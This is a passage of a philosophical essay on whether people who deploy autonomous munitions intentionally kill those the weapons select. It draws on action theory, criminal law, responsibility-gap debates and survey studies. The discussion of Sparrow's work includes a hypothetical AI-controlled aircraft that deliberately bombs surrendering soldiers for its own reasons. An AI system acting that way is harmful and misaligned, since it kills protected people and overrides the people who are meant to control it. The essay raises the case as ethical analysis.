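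But Bratman also describes a case closer to the commander's. A shooter has one gun and two targets close together, and is only skilled enough to aim at the pair. The shooter hits target 1. Bratman finds it plausible that the shooter intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. In the video game, by contrast, the player watched target 1, adjusted his aim by it, and stopped when he saw that he had hit it. The commander saw none of the 32 howitzers. The munition did track the one by the orchard, but that makes her like the player only if the machine's selection counts as part of her action.

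Bratman holds that people can also intentionally do some things they merely expect to do. A marathon runner who knows he is wearing out a treasured pair of shoes may wear them out intentionally, though he doesn't intend to. This doesn't obviously help the defender, because the runner expects to wear out those very shoes. The commander expected that some crew or other would die, but if she had considered this crew at all, she would have expected them to live.

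Each howitzer had a 4 in 32 chance of being hit, or 1 in 8. Low odds don't by themselves stop a killing from being intentional. A sniper who skillfully makes a shot he would miss seven times out of eight kills his target intentionally. But he directs his skill at that particular man. Nothing the commander did made this crew more likely to die than any of the other 31, so on a view like Mele and Moser's, it was largely luck that this crew died rather than another.

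In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien discusses a case in which Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. It opens, and Bill dies. Ordinary people tend to say that Joan intentionally killed Bill but did not intentionally open box eight. Quillien proposes that people call an outcome intentional if the agent's desire for it was a strong cause of it. They consider whether the outcome would have happened without the desire, and whether the desire would still have produced it if the circumstances had been slightly different.

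The gunner's crew are like Bill in one way and like box eight in another. They would have lived if the commander had not wanted to kill howitzer crews, but they would also usually have lived if she had repeated the attack with small changes in the wind and the search paths. Quillien's theory therefore gives a mixed answer, and people may well disagree about the case.

We also have reason not to rely too heavily on the train bomber example, because our certainty about it may partly reflect how terrible his crime was. People usually say that someone who hits a target by sheer luck did not do so intentionally. But Quillien reports an experiment by Joshua Knobe in which participants said that a man who killed his aunt with a very lucky shot had killed her intentionally. *On trying to save the simple view* (2006) describes growing evidence that in moral cases people are more willing to say that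 someone did something intentionally than that he intended to do it.

"She intentionally killed this crew" is defensible if it means that she intentionally killed a howitzer crew and this was the crew. In this modest sense, she intentionally killed the gunner and his comrades but not the passer-by, whose death was no part of her plan. This is probably what people usually mean when they say that the enemy killed a soldier intentionally. The claim is doubtful at best in a stricter sense, which requires that she was trying to kill this crew in particular. The principle about groups is acceptable in the modest sense, and the deployment argument can support a conclusion only in that sense.

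### "She intentionally chose this crew over that one"

This is false because the commander never settled on a crew. Indifference alone would not make it false, since, as Bratman observes, people sometimes settle on one of several options that they find equally attractive. A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup tins intentionally takes one of them, and a sniper who doesn't care which of two officers he shoots still has to aim at one.

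She did not choose among the 32 crews, but she did make broader choices, such as targeting howitzers rather than lorries. If she sent the munitions to this valley because it had more guns than the next one, she intentionally put these 32 crews at risk rather than the crews in the next valley.

A defender might reply that the commander intentionally left the choice to chance. She did intentionally leave it to a process she couldn't predict, but that isn't the same as choosing the person the process selects. Suppose an officer makes ten prisoners draw lots and has the loser shot. He intentionally kills the loser, but he didn't choose him over the other nine, and he may have used lots to avoid having to choose. Yet he is more closely connected to his victim than the commander is to hers, because after the draw he knows who lost and has to decide whether to have him shot. At that point he forms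 an intention to kill that particular man. In the howitzer attack, nobody was in that position between the munition's selection of its target and the crew's death.

### Snipers, barrages, mines and submunitions

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers have always killed people they did not choose. A sniper picks his victim, but soldiers do much of the killing in war without picking out particular people.

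An artillery officer picks only a trench and a time. American bomber crews over Germany in the Second World War could not have chosen individual victims, because their bombing was too imprecise. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), half of their bombs exploded more than 3,300 feet from their targets, and the air force sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to improve the odds of a hit.

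Someone who lays a mine chooses where it will attack but not when. Work describes the CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that was anchored to the deep ocean floor and listened for submarines. If it detected a hostile one in wartime, it would release a torpedo. Whoever laid it had a conditional intention to attack, which might apply to a submarine that arrived months later, perhaps with a crew who had not yet joined the navy when the mine was laid.

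Submunitions come closest to the howitzer case. The CBU-105, which American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a dispenser that glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small charges. Each charge uses laser and infrared sensors to select an armoured vehicle and attack it. Nobody decides which vehicle, yet the Department of Defense classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the group. To put this in Quine's terms, the person who releases it has a relational intention about the group and only a notional one about its members:

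- ∃g (g is a group of vehicles, and he intends that ∃x (x belongs to g, and a charge destroys x))

The howitzer commander believed there were guns somewhere in the area, but she had not identified even a group of them, such as a column on a road. But for the individual crew, this makes less difference than the official categories suggest, because nobody picks out the crew that a submunition kills either.

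If artillery officers intentionally kill the men in the trenches they shell, then the commander intentionally killed the howitzer crews, at least in the modest sense. Critics can't deny this just because she didn't choose them individually, unless they also accept that most soldiers killed by shellfire in the First World War were killed unintentionally. The precedents show that a killing can be intentional even when nobody chose the victim.

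Cases like the barrage don't show that somebody chose the victim. If the complaint is that no human picked the gunner, it applies to the barrage too. Defenders may say that we have long accepted this in war. Critics may answer that we shouldn't have, or that victims are owed some individual attention. Both answers concern morality rather than what anyone intended.

The commander's attack is not exactly like a barrage either, since an officer fires a barrage at a place where he judges the enemy to be. She had only an area to search, and such areas can be large. The optimal target area for a CBU-105 is 1,500 by 500 feet. Work also describes the LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that American engineers designed to hunt missile launchers over 62 square miles, more than 2,000 times that area. The Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially if the weapon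 searched a larger area or for longer.

When a weapon covers a larger area or stays active for longer, the deployer can still have a general intention, but she knows less about the people it will apply to. Someone who lays a minefield and leaves it armed for 15 years, still meaning it to kill enemy soldiers, may intentionally kill a soldier who was four years old when she laid it.

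## Is the machine's selection a separate decision?

If the howitzer commander had sent six soldiers with anti-tank rockets instead of six munitions, we would naturally say that the soldier who fired at the gun by the orchard killed the gunner, because his decision came between her order and the death. If a munition's selection of a target came between them in the same way, it is doubtful that the commander killed the gunner, and therefore doubtful that she did so intentionally, even in the modest sense.

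### When another person's act intervenes

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with people who bring about harm through someone else's actions. In 1996, a man named Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was not manslaughter. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes the judges' reasoning that nobody causes an informed adult of sound mind to do what he freely decides to do. The judges cited the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that I can urge you to do something, and make it much more likely that you will, without causing you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Lawyers call a free act that interrupts causation a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

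The judges listed exceptions for the young, for people who aren't fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, deception and mistake. They also quoted the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, for whom a second person's intervention relieves the first of criminal responsibility only if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two are not acting in concert. Soldiers act in concert with their commander, so this rule wouldn't excuse her for what they did on her orders, but it would still affect how we describe what she did. For Williams, perpetrators cause a crime, while accomplices encourage it or help.

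In a case Blomberg describes, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, predicting that Omar will decide to take revenge, and Omar shoots Mouzone. Stringer would not be liable in any legal system Blomberg knows of, although he intended the death and it happened as he planned. If a munition were related to its deployer as Omar is to Stringer, a deployer could intend that a howitzer crew die, and the crew could die as she planned, without her having killed them.

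But even a free choice doesn't always interrupt causation. In *Wallace, R v* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a woman who threw acid over Mark van Dongen in 2015, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain. In January 2017, Belgian doctors ended his life at his request. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary, so the attack had not caused his death, and she withdrew the murder charge. The appeal judges overturned her ruling. At an earlier stage, another judge had compared van Dongen to a man who throws himself off a cliff because an attacker has set him on fire. If even a competent adult's considered decision may not interrupt causation, a critic has to show that a munition's "choice" is of a kind that does, not just that the munition chooses in some sense.

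### The innocent agent

If a poisoner tells a nurse that a syringe contains medicine and she gives the injection, the poisoner is the murderer. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent, meaning a person who is used as an instrument of a crime but isn't guilty of it. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, argues that the poisoner is the perpetrator and not merely an accessory. He adds the condition that we must be able to regard the innocent agent's act as the instigator's own. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense Innocent Agency and Causation*, replies that the existing law of complicity makes a special doctrine unnecessary for such cases. Their disagreement is about how the law should hold the poisoner liable.

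A machine can fill the same role as the nurse. Capps points out that if Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter commits theft, even though he never touches the wallet. In that example Peter has chosen his victim. But if he programs the drone to take a wallet from anyone on a crowded platform, and it takes Violet's, he has surely still stolen her wallet. The fact that the drone selected her would be no defence, and charging him only with helping would be odd.

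The commander's munitions are more like Peter's drone than like Omar. A munition doesn't know that there are people in the howitzer, has no purpose of its own, and can't refuse, whereas the nurse could at least have checked the label. So its selection doesn't interrupt causation the way a free and informed act does, and the killing is the commander's.

This answers the objection that something else did the killing, but it doesn't establish what the commander intended. The poisoner is a murderer both because he used the nurse and because he wanted the patient dead. If a careless pharmacist had mislabelled the syringe, the nurse would still have unknowingly killed the patient, but nobody would have intended the death.

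### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A more sophisticated weapon might fall somewhere between an instrument and a free agent. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should charge here. He thinks a war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

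Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are to blame. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

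The commanding officer is a more natural candidate for responsibility. When a shell lands in the wrong place, we hold the officer who ordered the firing responsible, even for deaths he didn't intend. Sparrow accepts that we could treat an autonomous weapon the same way if its autonomy were only unreliability. But he thinks the orders given to a truly autonomous machine influence what it does without determining it. He concludes that if the machine really chooses its own targets, we can't fairly hold the commander responsible for the deaths.

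On Sparrow's view, we can hold something, including a machine, morally responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. If we punished the machine and then learned that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes a less demanding standard. It describes "machine guilt" as an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after it has done wrong. Such a state might well make robots safer, but a grieving family seems unlikely to accept it as punishment.

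Sparrow's best analogy is with child soldiers. They make many decisions that the adults who send them into battle don't control, but they aren't fully responsible for killing someone. This needn't be because children are unpredictable, since Sparrow notes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He thinks advanced weapons could similarly have too much autonomy for us to attribute their acts to the people who deployed them, but too little to be responsible themselves.

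The weakest part of Sparrow's case is his argument against holding the commander responsible. It requires that the machine *could* have attacked other targets in a sense that means more than that we can't predict it, and Sparrow admits that this "could" must "remain somewhat mysterious". He also doesn't apply the argument to weapons like the howitzer commander's. He says that existing autonomous weapons are still analogous to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Simpson and Müller, in a reply to Sparrow, go further and argue that the ordinary way of assigning responsibility also works for killer robots, and that some lethal malfunctions could be permissible.

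### Robillard's dilemma

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks it is incoherent to say, as Sparrow does, that a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, the weapon is either a genuine agent or a human institution in physical form, like an office full of people following procedures, except that the procedures are in software.

If the weapon isn't an agent, Robillard says, responsibility falls on the people behind it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. But then it may have rights or interests, and it could be seriously wrong to switch it off or make it fight for us. Anyone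 who agrees with Leveringhaus that the weapons execute human decisions will prefer to say that they aren't agents.

The dilemma works well against the idea that using a machine might leave no one responsible, but less well as a claim about decisions. A guard dog that attacks one burglar and ignores the other has, in some ordinary sense, picked him, and we don't hold the dog morally responsible. Sparrow's child soldiers make decisions in a much fuller sense. So it isn't incoherent in general to talk about decisions without responsibility. Robillard could correctly reply that the owner is responsible for what the dog does, but he would then be conceding that the owner can be responsible for a selection the owner didn't make. His remark that a weapon's responsibility would be proportional to its autonomy also fits awkwardly with a strict division between agents and non-agents.

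A system, such as a lottery machine, also doesn't have to be an agent to make selections that its user neither chose nor could predict. The commander couldn't predict which guns her munitions would hit because she didn't know where the guns were. If she had known every gun's position, the wind and the search paths, she could in principle have worked out which four would be hit.

Weapons that learn are harder to predict. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes autonomous weapons from weapons that *have* autonomy. An autonomous weapon works without oversight but stays within the limits of its programming, however complicated learning has made that programming. A weapon with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and reject them. Bellaby holds that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, even if they can't directly control or reasonably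 predict it. He counts this as a reason not to use such weapons, since it forces operators to take the blame for decisions increasingly distant from their own. A reader commenting on Robillard's blog post argued that if some people program a weapon to learn and others program it to fire based on what it has learned, it may be very difficult in practice to say who should answer for a death, even if somebody should.

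Whether a user intends a strike depends partly on what she can't predict. The commander intended to destroy howitzers in general, even though she didn't know which ones the munitions would find. But suppose the software had learned for itself what counts as a howitzer, and had come to include any long vehicle parked under trees. It would no longer be doing what she intended, whether or not it was a moral agent. If it struck a timber lorry, she might well be responsible for using software she didn't understand, but she wouldn't have intended the driver's death.

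Resolving the dispute between Sparrow and Robillard would not show whether the deployment argument succeeds, because people can be responsible for deaths they didn't intend. Stringer's case shows that someone can also intend a death for which the law doesn't hold him responsible.

### Two degrees of delegation

In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) defends autonomous weapons partly because they can spare people's consciences. He imagines a case in which some people must die to save many others, but whoever killed them would suffer lasting trauma or become more likely to do evil later. He thinks a machine should then do the killing, and he distinguishes two degrees of delegation. A human might decide that someone will have to die and let a machine carry out her decision. Or she might let a machine so sophisticated that it is "in effect a morally autonomous agent" decide *whether* anyone has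 to die.

The deployment argument fits the first kind of delegation, which includes the howitzer attack. The commander decided that howitzer crews should die, and the munitions put her decision into effect. Her own reason for the deaths was to stop the shelling, and we can state that reason without mentioning any reasons of the machine's, because the machine had none.

An example of the second kind is a general who puts a very advanced system in charge of a valley and tells it to work out whether anyone there must die for the sake of the campaign, and to attack only if so. She would be satisfied if it decided that nobody had to. If it kills a courier, the most we can say is that she had a conditional intention that the system kill anyone it concluded must die. In the howitzer attack, the condition was a fact about the world, that a vehicle was a howitzer. Here the condition is the system's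 own conclusion, and the general may have no idea what would lead to it. Similarly, a justice minister who appoints a judge with the power to pass death sentences accepts that the judge may condemn people, but doesn't intend the death of the first person the judge condemns.

It may also be wrong to treat such a machine as an instrument. If it is in effect a moral agent, its decision to kill the courier looks much more like a free and informed act than a munition's dive does. Defenders of the deployment argument therefore weaken their claim that the killing was the deployer's if they credit the machine with too much judgment. MacIntosh hopes it would make morally right choices without the pangs of conscience a human would feel, but a machine that can judge whether people should die and can't feel remorse sounds very like the kind Sparrow worried about.

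The two kinds of delegation are easy to confuse, because someone can set up the first without knowing whether anybody will die. A soldier who sets a sentry gun to fire at anyone crossing a fence doesn't know whether anyone will cross. But the soldier has already decided that anyone who crosses should die, so the gun "decides" whether there will be a death only in the loose sense that it detects whether someone has crossed. Conditions that call for judgment are harder to classify. If the gun is set to fire at anyone who is "hostile", the soldier has handed over part of the decision about who should die, and how much depends on how precisely "hostile" is defined.

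### The soldier and the munition

MacIntosh compares delegating to a machine with the way commanders routinely give soldiers authority to kill. The soldier applies his own detailed criteria, so the commander can't say in advance who will die, how, or when. Some people might think it wrong for her to keep her conscience clearer this way. MacIntosh replies that commanders repeatedly make decisions that lead to deaths, and can escape moral fatigue only if they don't also have to decide exactly whom to kill.

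This is a good defence of delegation, but it counts against the idea that the commander chooses the victims, since it works only because those detailed decisions are not hers. If she sends soldiers, each of them makes such decisions and forms an intention about the particular crew in his sights, whereas nobody does so if she sends munitions. Her own intention in both cases is to have some howitzer crews killed, and the munition's lack of intention doesn't make hers more specific.

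Another of MacIntosh's examples supports the same conclusion. A small group of people in a room must be stopped to save a larger group. Someone could throw a grenade into the room, killing some of them and injuring others at random. Or someone with super speed could push pieces of shrapnel into them one at a time, choosing who gets a fatal piece and who gets a minor wound. The physical effects are the same, but MacIntosh thinks the second method is morally worse if nobody in the room deserves to die more than anyone else. He recommends autonomous weapons for such cases partly because the only questionable decision anyone then has to make is whether to delegate the choice to the weapon.

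Whether or not MacIntosh is right that random killing is better, his argument requires that the person who uses the weapon is not using it to choose the victims. If she were, using it would be just as bad as handing out the shrapnel. MacIntosh, one of the strongest defenders of autonomous weapons, therefore agrees with critics who say that no human picked the gunner, but he counts this in the weapon's favour.

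The munition's selection is therefore not a separate decision, if a decision requires someone who decides. The commander still killed the gunner, but the selection wasn't part of her decision because she left the choice of target open.

### Can we measure the division of labour?

The numbers in the howitzer case roughly illustrate how much of the selection was the commander's. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that divides the possibilities in half. The target profile reduced 1,024 vehicles to 32, which takes five halvings, or 5 bits. Narrowing the 32 howitzers to the first one destroyed took another 5 bits, which came from the munition, along with the wind, the trees and the positions of the guns. By this measure, people and machine each seem to have done half of the selecting.

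The even split depends on where we start counting. If the country had 65,536 vehicles, choosing this area would add 6 bits to the human share, raising it to 11 bits out of 16. The split also depends on the design of the profile. Bellaby describes "personality strikes", in which the parameter for an attack is a known individual's identity. A profile that fitted only one person's car would supply all 10 bits, and the munition would only have to find the car.

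But bits don't measure intention. A sniper who picks one of two officers supplies only 1 bit, yet his choice is entirely intentional. Suppose the howitzer software had failed to recognise guns under camouflage nets, and half of the 32 had nets. The engineers' mistake would have supplied 1 bit by ruling out 16 crews, although nobody meant to spare them.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a more serious measure. It uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a result, in bits. If a result has possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. For 32 equally likely howitzers, this again comes to 5 bits. Human causal responsibility for what a system does is then:

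Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out, such as attacking or not attacking. The Ys are the information the automated part collects (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of that information (Yₐ) and the action it selects (Yₛ). The top line is the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know all the Ys. In the model, only the human can account for this uncertainty. A score of 1 means the action doesn't depend on the automation, and a score of 0 means the automation completely determines it.

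Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator makes the final decision on each attack. If X is the operator's decision and Y is the machine's classification, the score becomes H(X | Y) / H(X). In an invented example, the machine classifies half of all objects as targets, and the operator overrules it one time in ten, whichever classification it gives. Her decisions have an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.47 remains once we know the classification, so she scores 47 per cent. If she always followed the machine, she would score 0.

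In Douer and Meyer's main example, one object in five is a real target. The operator's score falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is to the difference between targets and other objects, because it is then rational for her to rely on it. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be misleading if she makes little difference to the outcome, and may expose her to unfair blame. Their model assumes that the system's behaviour stays stable, and their weapon example also assumes that the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is.

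Douer and Meyer's score measures causal responsibility, which they distinguish from legal and moral responsibility, and they average it over many possible events instead of judging a single death. It doesn't measure intention, and they don't claim it does. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin before each attack would score 1, even though the coin toss would have determined who was attacked.

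If we applied the formula to what happened after the launch, the howitzer commander would score 0, because no human did anything that could affect the strikes. An operator who looked at every crew on a screen, decided each time that they should die, and never disagreed with the machine would also score 0. Unlike the commander, though, this operator would have had a specific intention about each crew that died.

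## Are mistaken, incidental and unwanted deaths intentional too?

Besides the gun crews, the howitzer commander's attack killed the driver of the lorry that the software misidentified and the passer-by near one of the guns. Even if she meant the crews to die, the deployment argument doesn't obviously cover these two deaths. If she only wanted to wreck the guns, it may not cover the crews' deaths either.

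### The lorry driver

Suppose the driver was a civilian with a load of vegetables, and nobody on the commander's side wanted him dead. A defender of the deployment argument might still argue that his death was intentional by appealing to transferred intent, an idea from criminal law. In 1886, English judges upheld the conviction of Latimer, who had swung his belt at another man in a pub quarrel. The belt glanced off and badly cut a woman's face. Latimer hadn't meant to touch her, but the judges held that his intention to injure the man was enough to make him guilty of wounding her.

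Intent transfers only between harms of the same kind. A man named Pembliton threw a stone at people he had been fighting and broke a window. In 1874, judges quashed his conviction for malicious damage because he had meant to hit people, not property.

Critics object that intention doesn't transfer from one victim to another. Latimer intended to hurt the man, and he still hadn't intended to hurt the woman when the belt glanced off and hit her. The critics would rather convict him of trying to injure the man and recklessly injuring the woman, which more accurately describes what he did. A defender of the doctrine can reply that the crime requires only an intention to injure someone, which Latimer had. But this reply goes further than the principle about groups, which doesn't cover the woman's injury because it requires the harm to come about roughly as planned.

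Even if the doctrine is sound, it doesn't help with the lorry driver's case. Its purpose is to transfer guilt from the harm someone intended to the harm he caused, and the commander's intention to kill enemy gun crews was presumably lawful. In many American states, someone who shoots at an attacker in self-defence and hits a bystander can also plead self-defence for the bystander's injury, unless he was reckless. If a justification transfers along with an intention, the doctrine gives us no reason to treat the commander as the driver's murderer.

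The lorry strike was also a different kind of error from Latimer's, because his belt missed, whereas the munition hit what it dived at. When a person makes the second kind of mistake, we don't need transferred intent. Suppose a soldier sees the lorry through his sights, mistakes a pole under its tarpaulin for a gun barrel, and fires. His belief that the lorry is a howitzer is false, but it is still a belief about that lorry, which he intends to destroy and does. Like Hamlet, who intentionally killed the man behind the hanging, the soldier intentionally kills whoever is driving the lorry, although he doesn't intentionally kill a civilian.

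In the commander's attack, nobody had any belief about the lorry. The classifier, the part of the software that sorts sensor readings into howitzers and other things, misclassified it, and no human read the result. The engineers may have believed that the classifier would be wrong one time in twenty, and the commander may have believed that her munitions would mostly hit howitzers. These beliefs could both be true. So people may not have made any mistake about a target, and they certainly had no intention about the lorry. The driver's death wasn't intentional even in the modest sense in which the gunner's was, because the driver didn't fit the description of the people the commander meant to kill.

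The case would be a little different if the engineers had wrongly believed that only howitzers have a long barrel-shaped outline, and had written a profile that also fitted mobile cranes. Every strike on a crane would then result from a human mistake. But the mistake would be about a kind of vehicle, and the commander would still have intended to destroy only howitzers.

Suppose the driver was an enemy soldier carrying shells. The commander might be delighted, since she wanted to stop the shelling and had intended adversaries to die in her attack. But she had planned to kill howitzer crews, and the munition hit an ammunition lorry because its software failed. She didn't kill the driver intentionally, just as the beginner whose wild dart lands in the bullseye didn't hit it intentionally.

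The commander or the engineers may still be at fault. Pacholska's *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* describes more than a decade of legal dispute about who is responsible when AI-enabled weapons lead to violations of the laws of war.

### The passer-by

The passer-by's death came from a strike that went right. The traditional way to think about such deaths is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. In its standard form, the doctrine permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if:

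- the act isn't wrong in itself
- the agent intends only the good effect
- the bad effect isn't the means of achieving the good one
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one

A pilot may be allowed to bomb an arms factory although he expects to kill people living next door, but not to bomb the same people in order to frighten the government into surrender.

The passer-by's death did nothing to stop the shelling, just as the deaths of the factory's neighbours do nothing to further the pilot's aim. But the pilot expects the neighbours to die, whereas the commander knew at most that someone *might* walk past. The passer-by's death was a risk she took, which is even further from being intended than a foreseen side effect.

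It may still have been wrong to take that risk. Trumbull (2023) argues in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* that double effect is the moral basis for the rule permitting proportionate collateral damage, but that double effect can't justify attacks that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians. In his view, people lose their right to life only by doing something morally relevant. If he is right, an attack can wrong the people it kills even though nobody intended their deaths.

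Double effect also faces the problem of closeness, which is the difficulty of saying when two events are so close that anyone who intends one must also intend the other. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) imagined cave explorers with a stick of dynamite, trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the only way out. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die, because the two events are too close.

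If we count a death as intended whenever it is physically certain to follow from something the agent intends, then the explorers intend the fat man's death. But the pilot who attacks the factory also intends the deaths of anyone who lives close enough to it, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes him from the terror bomber. A narrower idea is that blowing a man to pieces *is* killing him, whereas blowing up a factory only causes the neighbours' deaths. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, instead asked whether the agent means to involve the victims in something because involving them serves the agent's purpose. The terror bomber does, even if he only needs the civilians to look dead until the war is over. The pilot who attacks the factory does not, because involving the neighbours does nothing for his purpose.

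The commander had no use for the passer-by either, and destroying a gun isn't the same as killing someone who is walking past it. The passer-by's death would count as intended only on the broad version, and only if we also ignored that the commander didn't know anyone was there.

Surveys of people's moral judgments might support double effect. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments with thousands of participants, including two tests of the doctrine. In the first, 71 per cent thought it permissible to redirect a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17 per cent thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to save five. However, only the second case involves pushing someone. The second test removed this difference by having someone divert the train onto a side track in both stories. When a man's body stopped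 the train, 53 per cent thought this permissible, compared with 64 per cent when a heavy object stopped it and a man in front of the object died. So people do seem to care whether a death is a means or a side effect, but the difference here was only 11 percentage points.

### What people call intentional

Ordinary speakers sometimes call a side effect intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. Some read that the programme would make money but harm the environment, and that the chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82 per cent said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23 per cent of the second group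 said he intentionally helped it.

In Knobe's second experiment, with 42 people, a lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing that this will move the men into the enemy's line of fire and that some of them will die. He says he doesn't care about them and only wants the hill. Of those who read this story, 77 per cent said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. When the same order took the men *out* of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he did that intentionally. The question was about exposing the soldiers to fire, so someone could answer yes without thinking that the lieutenant intentionally killed those who died.

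The chairman's results have replicated well. Klein and colleagues asked 7,982 people to rate intentionality on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the help. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the question to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population, and 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional, while 7.5 per cent called the help intentional. At least one study reported a result contrary to Knobe's pattern. In *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a paper on whether the effect can be replicated, Rasouli Manesh tested 16 stories on 416 Iranian students. Only 26 students read each story, but the study is a reason not to assume that the pattern appears everywhere and in every kind of story.

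Chu, Holmes and Traven (2020), in *Inferring Intentions from Consequences*, tested Knobe's idea on wartime decisions. Participants read about Alex, an American officer in Iraq who orders an attack on an insurgent weapons facility. In one version, Alex's team predicts that the attack will also kill captive civilians, and Alex says, "I don't care. I just want to get rid of the weapons." In another, the attack will save the captives. Further versions replaced the captives with a cultural heritage site. In the larger of the two surveys, with 783 people, about 79 per cent of those who read about a bad result called it intentional, compared with 36 per cent of those who read about a good one, across the captive and heritage-site versions combined. People who thought the order more immoral also tended to think the result more intentional.

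A defender of the deployment argument can't easily use Alex's case to show that the passer-by's death was intentional, even as people ordinarily use the word. Alex knew about the captives and roughly how many there were, and announced that they didn't matter. The commander knew nothing about the passer-by, and we haven't supposed that she was callous. If she had learned that a school party would be walking past the guns and launched the munitions anyway, not caring about the children, most people would probably say that she killed them intentionally.

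It isn't clear what they would mean by it. According to Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, Knobe and some others think the concept of intentional action is partly moral. Other philosophers think participants infer something further about the chairman's attitudes, or simply make a mistake. The German data don't show which of these explanations is right. Knobe himself warned that ordinary usage doesn't settle whether side effects are intentional, since people might call them intentional and be wrong. People can also blame someone for a harm without calling it intentional. In the German study, 110 people denied that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment but still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6.

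People distinguish intended from foreseen deaths if someone draws the distinction for them. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon* describes six survey experiments by Roblin, in which support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. Support also seems to depend on whether the victim's identity is known. *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) asked 2,204 people whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if a bystander would die too. Few approved if the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did if the bystander's identity was unknown. An autonomous weapon's deployer usually doesn't know who the bystanders will be, so the public may judge her more leniently than a pilot who saw them.

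These findings indicate how people are likely to talk about and judge a strike. They don't show that the deployer killed someone *because* she set out to, which the defender must show for the deployment argument to succeed. If the passer-by's death is intentional only in the sense that the environmental damage was, calling it intentional expresses disapproval of the deployer and does nothing to reassure critics.

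### Sixty strikes and three mistakes

One wrongful strike can be a surprise, but a long series of strikes without one would be more surprising. Suppose a general approves 60 engagements, each with a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone who isn't a lawful target, and suppose that the errors are independent. The chance that all 60 strikes are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, so the chance of at least one wrongful strike is:

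1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

The average number of wrongful strikes is 60 × 0.05, or three. The general can be about 95 per cent sure that at least one strike will go wrong, and equally sure of each particular strike that it will go right. In the notation we used for spies and howitzers, she believes that ∃x (x is one of the strikes, and x is wrongful), but there is no particular strike that she believes is wrongful.

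The munitions share software, so their errors may not be independent. In an extreme case, there might be a 5 per cent chance that an update has ruined the classifier and all 60 strikes go wrong, and a 95 per cent chance that none do. The expected number of mistaken strikes is still three, but the general can now be fairly confident that there will be none.

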